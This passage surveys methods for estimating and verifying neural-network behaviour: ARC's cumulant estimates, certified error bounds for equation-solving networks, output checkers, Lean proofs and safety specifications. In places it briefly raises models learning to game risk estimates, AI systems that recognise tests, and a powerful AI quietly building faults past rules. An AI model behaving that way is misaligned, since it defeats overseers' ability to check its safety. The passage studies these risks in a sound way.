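ARC has made more progress with networks that nobody has trained, whose weights are still random. The basic idea is easiest to see in the two-neuron network from the first section, which approximates the absolute value. Suppose its input x follows a standard bell curve, or normal distribution. Each neuron's value before the ReLU, z, is then also normal, with some mean μ and standard deviation σ, and an exact formula gives the average after the ReLU:

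```
average of max(0, z)  =  μ·Φ(μ/σ) + σ·φ(μ/σ)
```

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. Applying this formula to both neurons gives an average output of 0.8023. A sampler would need about 360,000 runs to get a typical error of 0.001.

In a deeper network, the values that leave a ReLU are no longer normal. But each neuron in the next layer adds up many of them, and a sum of many weakly related quantities is close to normal. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) track the remaining difference by describing each layer's values with numbers called *cumulants*. First-order cumulants are means. Second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, which measure how pairs of neurons vary together. Cumulants of third and higher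 order are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far the values are from normal.

- The method starts with the cumulants of the inputs. Each input has mean 0 and variance 1, and every other cumulant is zero.
- When the network multiplies by weights, an exact rule gives the new cumulants.
- When it applies a ReLU, the new cumulants are infinite sums, and the method keeps only the leading terms.
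- At the end, the estimate is the first-order cumulant of the output.

Dropping terms is safe for pairs of different neurons because their covariance is typically around 1/√n in a network with n neurons per layer, and higher powers of such a small number soon become negligible. A neuron's covariance with itself doesn't shrink as n grows, so Wu and colleagues calculate those terms separately. When they left out this correction and a related one, the error stopped falling as the network got wider.

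They proved that their best version reaches a given squared error n times faster than sampling, up to a constant factor. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, a small enough target error, and polynomials in place of ReLUs. It also concerns the average over random weights, and the unknown constant means that it doesn't say how wide a network has to be. Wu and colleagues therefore ran tests on ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer:

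| Hidden layers | Operations compared with sampling, for the same error |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | About 1,000 times fewer |
| 4 | 10 to 100 times fewer, and in some cases under 1/100 |
| 8 | More than sampling once the method tracks fourth-order cumulants |

These figures count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) says the current code often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimised it for the hardware.

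The advantage is larger for rare outputs. In one test with four layers, the method estimated the probability that a neuron exceeds a high threshold. For probabilities around 1 in 570,000, its typical error was below 30%, using about as much computing as 5,695 sample runs. That many runs would almost always produce no such event, so sampling would give an estimate of zero.

### Sampling is hard to beat in deep networks

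Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows in proportion to (depth/width)^K, where K is the highest order of cumulant the method tracks. ARC and the company AIcrowd tested this trade-off in a public contest in 2026. In the first round, the networks had 32 layers of 256 neurons, and contestants could use any method within a fixed computing budget. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations on sampling. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant's survey of the published entries, reports that a method limited to first- and second-order cumulants had about 40 times the squared error of plain sampling. The gain from ARC's third-order method shrank with depth, from 46-fold with 4 layers to 1.3-fold with 32, where the method was also unstable.

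One team concentrated on analytic methods but later decided they were "the wrong branch". *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* describes how the team misread a comparison table and believed for some time that these methods were winning. The team's final entry, an improved form of sampling, beat ordinary sampling by a factor of 2.2.

For the second round, the organisers chose 16 layers of 1,024 neurons to make cumulant methods more competitive. This lowered the ratio of depth to width from 1/8 to 1/64, and the result was very different from the first round's. In *Everything we tried*, the contestant 504aldo, then in about tenth place, measured a 200-fold advantage over sampling for a method that extends ARC's. Claude wrote all the code under 504aldo's direction.

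Better sampling methods also compete strongly with estimating behaviour from the weights in language models. In 2025, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared methods for estimating how often small language models produce a particular rare word. One method, activation extrapolation, fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and extrapolates to the rare case. The other, importance sampling, picks inputs that make the rare word more likely, then corrects the estimate for that bias.

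Suppose a certain trigger occurs in 1 of 10,000 inputs, and a model produces the rare word in 20% of those cases and never otherwise. The true rate is 1 in 50,000, so the word would probably not appear in 1,000 ordinary runs. If an importance sampler put the trigger in half of its 1,000 inputs, the word would appear about 100 times. Since the trigger is 5,000 times as common in these inputs as in real ones, each appearance counts as 1/5,000. The estimate is (100/5,000)/1,000, or 1 in 50,000, which matches the true rate.

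Both methods beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. Importance sampling still relies on a search to find inputs that cause the behaviour, so it could badly underestimate a behaviour whose trigger is hard to find. An estimate from the weights might avoid this weakness, but nobody has yet shown this for a language model.

### Why trained networks are harder

The cumulant method works on random networks because the terms it drops are small, but training can make some of them large. Suppose two neurons behave like independent coin tosses, and training produces a third that is active when the first two match and inactive otherwise. Any two of the three are independent, so every covariance is zero, yet any two determine the third. A method that tracks only means and covariances would miss this relationship. Tracking every relationship among three, four or five neurons soon takes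 too much computation, so the method has to select the ones that matter.

ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the starting case, because every network begins with random weights. The next step would be an algorithm that updates a list of important relationships each time training adjusts the weights. ARC doesn't have that algorithm yet, but in 2025 it reported substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where only the weights after that layer are trained.

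One proposal is to find a compressed description of the trained weights and treat everything else about them as random. This assumes the important structure can be compressed, and ARC itself doubts that the idea works as stated. For example, a network might begin by scrambling its own weights with a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. A short description of the weights might then help little in predicting what the network does with the scrambled version.

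Another obstacle is that Wu and colleagues' method starts from a formula for the input distribution, such as a bell curve, and nobody has one for the requests people send to a language model. Wu and colleagues list this among the open problems.

### An estimate is not a guarantee

A mechanistic estimate can be badly wrong if things that look independent are not. In the example with three one-in-a-million conditions, suppose one input in a billion triggers all three. The true failure rate is then at least 10^−9, a billion times the estimate. Engineers made the same mistake when they assumed that separately written versions of a program would fail independently.

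The estimation algorithm may also be unable to detect a false explanation. With a compact proof, a flaw in the explanation only weakens the guarantee, but a mechanistic estimate based on a false explanation can be wrong. ARC accepts this because it wants accuracy on average over the randomness in training, and it argues that some true facts about a network can't be verified efficiently. For instance, if training happened to produce an unlucky set of weights out of many candidates, an algorithm that tracked the training could identify this but couldn't give a short proof of it. Average accuracy is a reasonable standard for comparing estimation methods, but it is less useful for deciding whether one particular network is safe.

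ARC also wants to use the estimates in training, so that a network learns to avoid rare disasters that never occur in its training examples. This could make the estimates less reliable, since training to lower an estimated risk also rewards weights for which the estimate is too low. When a commenter asked Christiano whether a model might learn to game the explanations, he replied that ARC would have to evaluate its methods against that case.

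He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems can do the research better than people. He also thinks that if the approach is going to fail, ARC has a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

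## The case for checking answers instead of the network

A network that factorises numbers doesn't have to be reliable. If it outputs 83 and 97 as the factors of 8,051, one multiplication shows that the answer is right, however the network found it. Some researchers apply this idea more widely. They are willing to use a network without explaining it, proving it correct or estimating its error rate, as long as something trustworthy checks each answer before anyone relies on it.

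Checking an answer without examining the network requires a criterion that applies to the answer itself. A solution to an equation can be checked by whether it satisfies the equation, so networks that solve equations are a natural place to try this approach.

### A network that solves the heat equation

A network can learn the temperature of a cooling rod as a function of position x and time t without examples of correct answers. Its developers pick positions and times, substitute the network's formula into the heat equation, and train the weights to reduce the mismatch between the equation's two sides. A network trained this way is called a physics-informed neural network.

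These networks usually don't use ReLU. The heat equation depends on how sharply the temperature profile curves, and a ReLU network computes a function made of straight pieces, which have no curvature. A common replacement is tanh, a smooth S-shaped function.

If v is the network's output, the mismatch is called the *residual*:

```
R = v_t − k·v_xx
```

If the same rod has k = 1/π² and a starting temperature of sin(πx), the exact solution is e^(−t)·sin(πx). Suppose the trained network computes v = e^(−0.98t)·sin(πx), which cools slightly too slowly. Then v_t is −0.98·v and k·v_xx is −v, so the residual is 0.02·v, which is never more than 0.02.

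To get from the residual to the error, subtract the heat equation for the true temperature u from the equation for v:

```
(v − u)_t = k·(v − u)_xx + R
```

The error therefore behaves like the temperature of a second rod, with a weak heater that adds R units of temperature per unit of time. Conduction only averages neighbouring temperatures, so it can't raise the highest one. If the network has the right temperature at both ends, this gives

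```
largest error at time t  ≤  largest error at the start + t · (largest size of R)
```

The network's starting temperatures are exact, so its error at t = 1 is at most 0.02. The actual error in the middle of the rod is 0.0074. Calculating the 0.02 bound requires only the network's formula and the equation, not the exact solution or any knowledge of the training. It is an a posteriori bound, like those for simulations.

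### Why the bound comes after training

Mathematicians have proved that a large enough network can approximate the solutions of many equations to any accuracy. But training still has to find the right weights. *Trustworthy AI in numerics* (Haugen, Stepanenko and Hansen, 2025) argues that nobody can guarantee in advance that it will, because the optimisation problems behind training are in many cases undecidable. In those cases, no algorithm can reliably get within a certain error of the best solution.

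For example, the task might be to minimize a·x + b·y, where x and y are non-negative and add up to 1. If a is smaller than b, the answer is x = 1 and y = 0. If b is smaller, the answer is x = 0 and y = 1. An algorithm can read any finite number of decimal places of a and b before it answers. If all the digits it has read agree, the next one could still make either number smaller. Answering x = y = 1/2 is then wrong by at most 1/2 in each coordinate, and no other answer has a better guarantee. Picking one of the two extremes at random is right half the time.

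Haugen and colleagues cite theorems with the same pattern for standard problems such as linear programming. An algorithm can find a solution if the allowed error is above some threshold, but below it no algorithm can, and even a randomised one can't be sure of succeeding more than half the time. They write that the same happens with the harder optimisation problems involved in computing networks.

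These are worst-case results, so they don't show that any particular training run has failed. In the small example, the wrong choice makes almost no difference because a and b are nearly equal. A network far from the ideal weights may likewise be nearly as accurate. A more common obstacle, which Haugen and colleagues also describe, is that training involves so many choices and such an irregular problem that people can rarely analyse it well enough to bound the result. The worst-case results and this practical difficulty are both reasons to check the finished network.

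### A certified error of 0.0051

Haugen and colleagues did this for a rod with the same starting temperature and k = 0.1, which is close to 1/π². Their network has two hidden layers of 128 neurons. They multiply its output by x(1 − x), which makes the temperature zero at both ends.

The residual of a real network is a complicated function, and a limit on it also has to hold between evaluation points. Haugen and colleagues divide position and time into 500 by 500 cells and calculate the residual and its slope at the centre of each. They then calculate a limit on how much the residual can bend within each cell by following the network's derivatives from layer to layer, much as bound propagation follows its values.

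The root mean square residual at the cell centres alone is about 0.000995. The guaranteed upper limit is 0.000997, so allowing for the points between the centres adds only 0.2%. The root mean square error in the starting temperatures is at most 0.000073.

An *energy estimate* turns these two numbers into a limit on the true error. It is a theorem about the heat equation, and for this rod it gives

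```
error  ≤  4.48 · (starting mismatch) + 4.83 · (residual)  ≈  0.0051
```

The "error" on the left is the sum of three measures. One is the root mean square error along the rod at the moment when it is largest, so this error is certainly below 0.0051.

This doesn't limit the maximum error, since the root mean square can be small even when the error has a narrow spike. A stronger estimate in the same paper bounds the root mean square of the error's slope by 0.0191. Because the error is zero at both ends, it can't exceed half that figure, so the network's temperature is within 0.01 of the true one at every point and every moment up to t = 1.

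The check is sound but not complete. If the limit is too high, the computer halves the size of the cells and tries again, and it may go on forever even though the network is accurate enough. The result also covers only one starting temperature, so a rod that starts differently needs another network and another check. As with a simulation, the real piece of metal may have a different k from the one used in the check.

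Haugen and colleagues suggest using the residual bounds in training to make networks easier to verify. This is safer than training a network to lower an estimate of its failure rate, because the residual bound is valid for every set of weights. A network with a low bound must therefore also have a small error.

### What the check costs

For this rod, the check takes far more computation than solving the equation. The finest finite-difference run in the section on simulations made 15,600 temperature updates, or about 47,000 multiplications, and had an a priori bound of 0.0018. Running the network once takes nearly 17,000 multiplications, so running it in each of 250,000 cells takes about 4 billion, not counting the derivatives and the training. The check therefore takes roughly 90,000 times as much work as the finite-difference run and gives a looser bound.

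The number of cells also grows quickly with the number of dimensions, as it does for any grid. For a heated plate, Haugen and colleagues used 67.5 million cells. For a solid block, they started with 500 million and split some of them further, but the guaranteed limit on the residual was still 89% above the estimate from the cell centres.

Nonlinear equations can be much harder. In *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks Approximating Differential Equations*, Ellinas, Nellikath and colleagues (2024) tested a network for Burgers' equation, a simple model of how shock waves form. They found no residual above 1 at a dense sample of points. After five hours, the best limit on the residual they had proved was 45 with α,β-CROWN and 2.8 million with their own method.

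Their method worked well on a model of an electrical generator, where it took under five minutes to bound the residual at 0.0031, the same as the largest value a search had found. But a small residual is little use if the solution starts in the wrong place. The network got the generator's starting angle wrong by up to 0.56, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the bound on its total error was 0.84.

*Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (2026) makes the related point that controlling the residual isn't enough to control the error unless the solution is also regular in a suitable sense. In *Learn and Verify*, Tanaka and Yatabe (2026) used interval arithmetic to get error bounds that a computer can check for ordinary differential equations, which have only one independent variable, such as time. They also got such bounds for solutions that grow to infinity in finite time.

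### One checker for many solvers

Checking an answer is more attractive when the solver can also supply evidence for it. Dovelos (2026) tested this in *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers*, using a model of a heart treatment that kills small areas of tissue with electric pulses. The solver must compute the electric field around an electrode and the impedance, here the resistance between the electrode and the ground.

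The solver returns a voltage for every point in the tissue and a separate description of the current. A small independent program checks that the voltages match the given values on the electrode and the ground, and that the current conserves charge. If both checks pass, the physics gives upper and lower bounds on the true impedance.

Two resistors in series, of 1 and 3 ohms, show how the lower limit works. With 1 volt across the pair, the voltage divides between them in the way that uses the least power. Suppose a solver wrongly puts 0.5 volts across each. The power would then be 0.5²/1 + 0.5²/3, or 0.333 watts. The true power can't be higher than that, so the total resistance must be at least 1²/0.333, or 3 ohms. A better guess, of 0.3 and 0.7 volts, raises the limit to 3.95 ohms, close to the true value of 4. A similar principle for currents gives the upper limit, and the gap between the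 limits shows how good the solver's answer was.

Dovelos used the checker to catch mistakes that a standard convergence test misses. He put five plausible one-line bugs into a correct program and ran each version on three increasingly fine grids. All five versions converged smoothly, but the checker caught every bug. One bug treated a grounded boundary as insulating and gave 94.16 ohms instead of 93.95, an error that few engineers would notice.

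Convergence tests that refine a simulation's grid compare the solver's results only with each other, so a program that solves the wrong equation can pass. Recktenwald's comparison with an exact solution would catch this error where such a solution exists.

Dovelos also tested three programs written by language models. One was correct, and the checker confirmed its impedance to within 0.1%. Another crashed. The third never solved the equation and was wrong by a factor of 1.5 million, yet its results also converged.

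The same checker works on networks. Dovelos trained small networks to predict the fields from one or two properties, such as the ratio between the conductivities of blood and tissue. The networks compute how to combine a few patterns taken from earlier solutions, rather than predicting every voltage separately. This guarantees that their output meets the checker's conditions.

| | Inside the training range | Outside it |
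| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests | 18 | 14 |
| Width of the certified range, relative to the impedance | At most 0.0021% | 0.3% to 25% |
| Certified range contains the true value | 18 | 14 |
| 90% interval from held-out data contains it | 17 | 0 |

The last row is an example of distribution shift. Intervals based on held-out data worked well on familiar inputs but failed every time on unfamiliar ones. The certified ranges stayed correct on the unfamiliar inputs but became wider, so the user could see that the network was less accurate there.

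The check can also fail to give a useful range for a network that is accurate by ordinary standards. Dovelos trained a larger network, a Fourier neural operator, to predict the voltage at each grid point. Its typical error was 0.36 thousandths of a volt in a field of 1 volt, but the certified range for the impedance was over 1,000 times as wide as the impedance itself.

The network's answer was wrong, not the checker. Near the electrode's corners, the grid lines are as little as a billionth of a metre apart. A difference of 0.0001 volts across such a gap implies a field of 100,000 volts per metre. The impedance calculated from the network's voltages was 98% to 99% too low.

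For the small networks, a prediction took about a thousandth of a second and checking it took about a second. That is about 30% of the 3.8 seconds that FEniCSx, a conventional package, took to solve the problem. If engineers use FEniCSx whenever the network's answer fails the check, the network saves time only if more than about 30% of its answers pass. Engineers also have to solve the problem a few dozen times to train the network.

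### Mathematics that a computer can check

Checking works best in mathematics, because a proof contains the evidence needed to check it. In a 1956 letter, the logician Kurt Gödel wrote that if a machine could find proofs quickly, mathematicians could leave yes-or-no questions to it. The question of whether every answer that is easy to check is also easy to find became the P versus NP problem.

In November 2026, AI models proved a famous result about an algebraic version of that problem, called VP versus VNP. It concerns two ways to get a single number from a square table. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), they are

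```
determinant = a·d − b·c
permanent   = a·d + b·c
```

For larger tables, the permanent and the determinant both add up products that take one number from each row and each column, but the determinant gives some products a minus sign. A table with 20 rows has about 2.4 × 10^18 such products. The minus signs allow a shortcut that computes the determinant in a few thousand steps, but no such shortcut is known for the permanent. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026) explains that even with the best known method using only addition and multiplication, the work keeps doubling as the table grows.

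In 1979, Leslie Valiant conjectured that no shortcut exists. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic published a proof by an internal version of Claude. According to Faisal's *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (2026), it consists of a 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of Lean, a language for machine-checkable proofs. OpenAI published its own proof less than four hours later, which took a different approach and used 440,000 lines of Lean, according to *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) from the Chinese outlet 新智元.

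Nobody can say how either model came up with its argument, but the proof can be checked without knowing that. Lean's checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the previous ones. Even if a model failed a thousand times before it succeeded, the final proof would be no less certain. The same is true of the proofs that Claude wrote about open-source software.

However, Lean can't check whether the theorem in the file is the one people care about. As the article in 新智元 points out, a definition might differ from the usual one, or an assumption might be missing. Such details matter in VP versus VNP. In some number systems 1 + 1 = 0, so plus and minus are the same, and the permanent equals the determinant. A theorem stating that the permanent is hard to compute in every number system would therefore be false, and a proof that covers all of them has to use a different formula for these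 cases.

People therefore still have to read the statement and its definitions, but not the proof. ProofBench, a test of how well AI models prove theorems, divides the work this way. According to Epoch AI, each problem comes with a Lean statement that has already passed review, the model writes a proof, and Lean's checker accepts or rejects it.

### Replacing the network with a program

Checking every answer adds time to each use of the network. If people could replace the network with a short program, they would need to verify that program only once.

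One way to get such a program is to extract it from a trained network. In *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), Eric Michaud, Max Tegmark and colleagues automated this for small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a few numbers as memory. Their method, MIPS, looks for a way to relabel the memory states as whole numbers. The network can then be described by a table that gives the next state and the output for each combination of state and input. MIPS searches for simple formulas that reproduce this table and writes them as Python code.

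For a network that adds two binary numbers, reading a pair of digits at a time from the right, MIPS recovered the method that people learn at school. In outline, the program repeats two lines:

```
digit = (a + b + carry) mod 2
carry = 1 if a + b + carry is at least 2, otherwise 0
```

The network's memory turned out to hold the carry. Once the program is in this form, proving by induction that it adds correctly takes only a few sentences.

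Michaud and colleagues tried MIPS on 62 tasks that such networks can learn, and it produced a correct program for 32. The language model GPT-4 solved 30, including 11 that MIPS didn't. Both failed on 19. MIPS needs a network whose memory settles into distinct states, so it isn't suited to networks whose memory can take any value in a continuous range, such as the ones in AlgZoo that find the second-largest number.

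Short programs also exist for all 62 tasks. Nobody knows of a short program that recognises cats, and there may not be one. Any network can be written out as an ordinary program, as Urban did with two lines per neuron, but the result is as hard to understand as the weights. Extracting a program therefore helps only if the program is much simpler than the network.

If people can state precisely what the program should do, they may not need a network. A language model can write the program together with a proof that it meets the specification. Yao (2026) studies this approach, known as "vericoding", in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, and notes that verified code has been too expensive for most production software but that language models can speed up the work. Verifying either the network or the program in advance also avoids the need to check answers during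 use, which matters for a system such as collision avoidance, where there may be no time to reject an answer and find another.

### Answers that nobody can check in time

Some answers are easy to check only in part. If a network proposes a delivery route of 100 kilometres, adding up the distances confirms its length but doesn't show whether a shorter route exists. To show that the route is at least close to the shortest, the network would have to supply further evidence, such as a proof that every route is at least 99 kilometres long. Good evidence of this kind can be as hard to find as the route itself.

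Anyone can check a weather forecast against the actual weather, but only once the forecast is no longer useful. Forecasters could check earlier whether a network's output fits the equations of motion, as with the rod. But a forecast can fit the equations perfectly and still be wrong, because the measurements it started from were slightly off. The atmosphere is chaotic, so any valid limit on the resulting error soon becomes too loose to be useful.

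Open-ended advice usually can't be checked against a clear criterion, even later. If someone asks a language model whether to change careers, software can check the arithmetic in the reply and confirm that the courses it recommends exist. But it has no equivalent of a residual to measure how far the advice is from the best advice. The person can judge whether the advice sounds sensible, but they asked because they didn't know what to do, and they will never see how the other choice would have turned out.

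## Whether there is a specification to check against

Career advice clearly has no criterion for a right answer, and neither do some tasks a child can do, such as noticing a pedestrian in a photograph.

A network receives a photograph as a long list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel. A complete specification of a pedestrian detector would have to state which of these lists show a pedestrian. A sorting program is easier to specify, because checking that a list is in order is easier than putting it in order. But checking the answer to a yes-or-no question amounts to answering it. A specification that a computer could evaluate would therefore be a perfect pedestrian detector, and nobody would need to train a network.

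"Harmless" is even harder to specify, because harm depends on more than the text a chatbot writes. A genuine photograph misleads people if someone posts it with a false caption, and a true statement can mislead them too.

Researchers therefore prove other properties that a good network should have. Each of these properties rules out some bad networks and lets others pass.

### Properties that stand in for correctness

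The most common substitute is local robustness. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write it as a formula for a network f and a known input x₀:

```
if  |x − x₀| ≤ ε   then   |f(x) − f(x₀)| ≤ δ
```

Here ε and δ are small constants. A network that labels every picture "cat" passes this test everywhere. Verifiers therefore usually start from a picture that a person has labelled and require the network to give that label to every picture within ε of it. This establishes correctness only near the labelled pictures. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which ε is 1/255, one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. The benchmark's two networks label only 60% and 62% of unaltered test pictures correctly.

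Requiring robustness around every possible picture would be too strict. Changing each pixel value by at most 1/255 of its range at a time can turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog in 255 steps. If no step may change the label, the cat and the dog must get the same label.

Ideally, a specification would cover exactly the inputs that the network will receive in use. As Cordeiro and colleagues point out, that set usually has no precise definition, so people approximate it with small regions around the training examples.

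Regions of this kind are also used to represent the meaning of a sentence. The safeNLP benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues include, concerns chatbots that must admit to being machines when a user asks. The benchmark's designers took a question such as "are you a robot?", generated many rephrasings, and used a neural network to turn each one into 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box that contains all of these points. The verifier has to prove that a second, small network classifies every point in the box as the same kind of question. But a new rephrasing may fall outside the box, and some points inside it may not correspond to any sentence. The proof also doesn't cover what the chatbot says next.

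Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate the remaining useful life of an aircraft part from a series of sensor readings. Their properties are of three types. The first is *monotonicity*, which means that the output moves in only one direction as some input rises. It is checked near a given set of readings, for shifts of 5% to 20%. The second is robustness when between 2 and 16 of the readings change by 5% to 40%. The third requires the estimate to stay within an expected range whenever the readings lie within certain limits. A network that overestimated every part's life by 500 hours would still pass the first two types. Checking the third type could reveal the error, but only if the expected ranges are narrow enough and the limits include the readings in question.

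Physical limits tie a network more closely to its task. Another benchmark uses networks that plan how to run a power grid for a given demand. The verifier checks four kinds of constraint:

- The power flowing into each junction equals the power flowing out.
- No transmission line carries more than its limit.
- Every generator stays within its range.
- Every voltage stays within its range.

The network rarely satisfies all four constraints exactly, so the property requires only that the worst violation stay below a tolerance for every demand close to a chosen one. A plan can meet all four constraints and still cost far more than necessary. The benchmark's designers also set the tolerances partly to suit the competition, adjusting them by testing whether a simple gradient search could find a counterexample. A proof therefore doesn't show that a grid operator would accept the remaining violations.

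The most complete specifications come from tasks where the right answers already exist. For example, a database can use a network to predict where it has stored a record. The database holds the true positions, so the specification can list a permitted range of outputs for each range of inputs. The collision-avoidance engineers could have written a similar specification from their look-up table, although a network that matched the table exactly would have repeated its late warnings.

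### Describing the world instead of the pixels

Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, found a way to specify a vision task without defining anything in terms of pixels. They describe the situations that can occur in the world, called the *state space*, and how each situation produces an image, called the *observation process*. Each situation includes the right answer, so nobody has to work it out from the image.

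In one example, a camera is mounted one metre above a straight road. It can be up to 2 metres to either side of the centre line and point up to 60 degrees left or right. It takes greyscale pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, and a network estimates the camera's position and angle from each one. Geometry determines what every pixel shows, because the model world contains only a road, three painted lines and a black sky.

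The method, called Tiler, works as follows:

- It divides the state space into small tiles, each half a centimetre wide and a tenth of a degree across. There are 960,000 of them.
- For each tile, it calculates the range of brightness that each pixel can have.
- A verifier finds the lowest and highest outputs the network can give for pixels in those ranges.
- Tiler compares these outputs with the true positions in the tile.

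Suppose a tile covers positions from 50.0 to 50.5 centimetres, and the network's output for that tile always lies between 47 and 54 centimetres. The error is then at most 4 centimetres, the larger of 54 − 50.0 and 50.5 − 47.

The calculation took about 15 hours on 40 processors. It proved that the network's estimate of position is never wrong by more than about 63 centimetres, and its estimate of angle by more than 7.13 degrees. Those limits are loose for steering a car, but much of the looseness reflects the network's actual errors. Yang and Rinard tested individual pictures and found errors as large as 46 centimetres and 4.08 degrees. For 99% of the state space, the guaranteed limit on the position error is about 13 centimetres.

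Yang and Rinard present their work as the first proof that a network is correct, to within a tolerance, on every input of interest. Zakrzewski's earlier work on fuel gauges had a similar structure, with a computer model of the tank instead of the road, but his networks took a few sensor readings as input rather than an image.

Like other grid methods, Tiler is practical only when a few quantities are enough to describe the world. Adding one pedestrian, whose position takes two numbers with 1,000 possible values each, would multiply the work by a million, from 15 hours to about 1,700 years. The proof also covers only pictures of the model road, not a real road with shadows, rain and other cars. Yang and Rinard know of no practical way to tell whether a given picture is one that their model could produce.

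One way to get more realistic pictures is to train a second network to generate them. *Generate and Verify* (2020) describes a method that trains this network to turn a state of the world into a picture, connects it to the network under test, and verifies the two as one. If the proof fails, the verifier usually returns a state of the world, from which the second network generates the picture that caused the mistake. A benchmark in the 2026 competition uses the same idea for pictures of a vehicle at a chosen distance.

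Using a network to draw the images replaces the geometry with another unverified network. Suppose someone asks for a vehicle at 30 metres, the first network draws it at 20, and the second estimates its distance as 30. The combined network passes verification, although the second network would misjudge a real vehicle at 20 metres.

### The dispute over safety guarantees

Some researchers want to use the same structure to guarantee the safety of powerful AI systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose three components:

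- A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* establishes that the system meets the specification, provided that the world model is right.

In Yang and Rinard's experiment, the road and the camera are the world model.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing isn't enough against skilled attackers or AI systems that can recognise tests. Their proposal allows weaker guarantees than absolute proof. For example, the specification can limit the probability of harm instead of ruling it out. Dalrymple's plan for Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British research agency ARIA, takes this approach.

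In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro propose computer chips that would run a powerful AI system only if it came with a proof that it obeys certain rules. They argue mainly that even a superintelligent system can't do something that is provably impossible. They expect such proofs for systems that people design to be verifiable, as the seL4 team did, rather than for arbitrary existing software. An untrusted AI could write both the design and the proof, and a simple trusted program would check them.

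Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that proofs are about symbols, not physical things. He gave the example of the Perseverance rover, where engineers used formal verification to rule out certain failures in the software that landed it on Mars. By one estimate, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails. The proof didn't cover the rest, which includes faulty hardware and the landing itself.

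Dickson also argued that the world models would be impossibly complex. Tegmark and Omohundro's examples include a machine that makes DNA and provably can't produce anything dangerous. Dickson wrote that to predict whether a new virus is harmful, scientists would have to simulate it in a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A body has about 36 trillion cells, so simulating one for a year would take roughly 10^18 times as much work, even if human cells were that simple. Scientists would also need detailed measurements of a body to start from. Finally, a buyer would have to know that the actual machine matches the one in the proof, with no hidden changes.

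Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, makes a related criticism in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says that even with a proof relative to a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather people spend that effort listing specific threats and asking why each would or wouldn't cause trouble. He likes formal verification and wants it to be one method among several.

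Omohundro replied that the critics had misread the proposal. A DNA machine could refuse any sequence without a digital signature from a regulator, and engineers could prove that the machine cannot bypass this check. The machine wouldn't need to predict what a sequence does to the body. He also pointed out that engineers already rely on models to build bridges that last for centuries. A computer could at least prove that a new design follows the engineers' rules.

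A good counterargument to the bridge example is that the rules work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could probably satisfy every written rule and still build in a fault, and a powerful AI working against people would be in that position.

The reply about DNA is stronger because people can state exactly what "signed by the regulator" means. However, the regulator still has to decide which sequences are safe without a formal definition of "safe". The proof would usefully prevent anyone from bypassing that decision, but it wouldn't show that the decision was right.

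Omohundro also argued from a theorem of Gödel's that if a system is safe, a proof of its safety must exist. But the theorem applies only to statements that are true in every possible world that fits the axioms. If the axioms leave out something about the real world, a system can be safe without being provably safe. It can also be provably safe and still fail, if an axiom is false. Omohundro himself gave the example of Rowhammer, an attack that reads the same memory cells over and over until nearby bits flip, which can't happen in the usual digital model of a chip. He concluded that the models need to include the physics of the chip.

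Events since 2024 have supported Omohundro's optimism about finding proofs and Dickson's doubts about models and specifications. Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a PhD mathematician by 2026, and AI systems have gone well beyond that. Claude's proofs about open-source libraries closely resemble his plan. Dickson had accepted that AI would help to find proofs, but doubted that it would soon supply the models and specifications. Claude's proofs needed only a model of the processor and operating system and a requirement not to crash, but a proof that a DNA sequence is harmless would still need a model of the human body.

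### A language for specifications

Even when people know which property they want, they may have trouble writing it down. Verifiers usually read the network from an ONNX file and the property from a file in a language called VNN-LIB. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that the first version of VNN-LIB was poorly suited to writing properties. The definition of local robustness above takes one line of mathematics, but for a network with 792 inputs and 10 possible labels it took a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB. Users also had to negate each property, describing a counterexample for the verifier to look for, and a mistake in that step could lead to a valid proof of the wrong property.

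A file's meaning was also uncertain. VNN-LIB had no official grammar, so different verifiers accepted incompatible versions. Users couldn't specify whether a proof should hold for exact numbers or for the rounded ones that computers use. ONNX has similar gaps. Its documentation described convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in one sentence without a formula.

Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, present a new version with a formal grammar, number types and a precise mathematical meaning for every statement. It can also refer to neurons inside a network and to several networks at once. Monotonicity shows why the last of these matters, because it compares two runs of the same network. Here is the main part of such a query, for a network with one input and one output:

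```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network f2
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input U real [1])
  (declare-output V real [1]))
(assert (<= X[0] U[0]))
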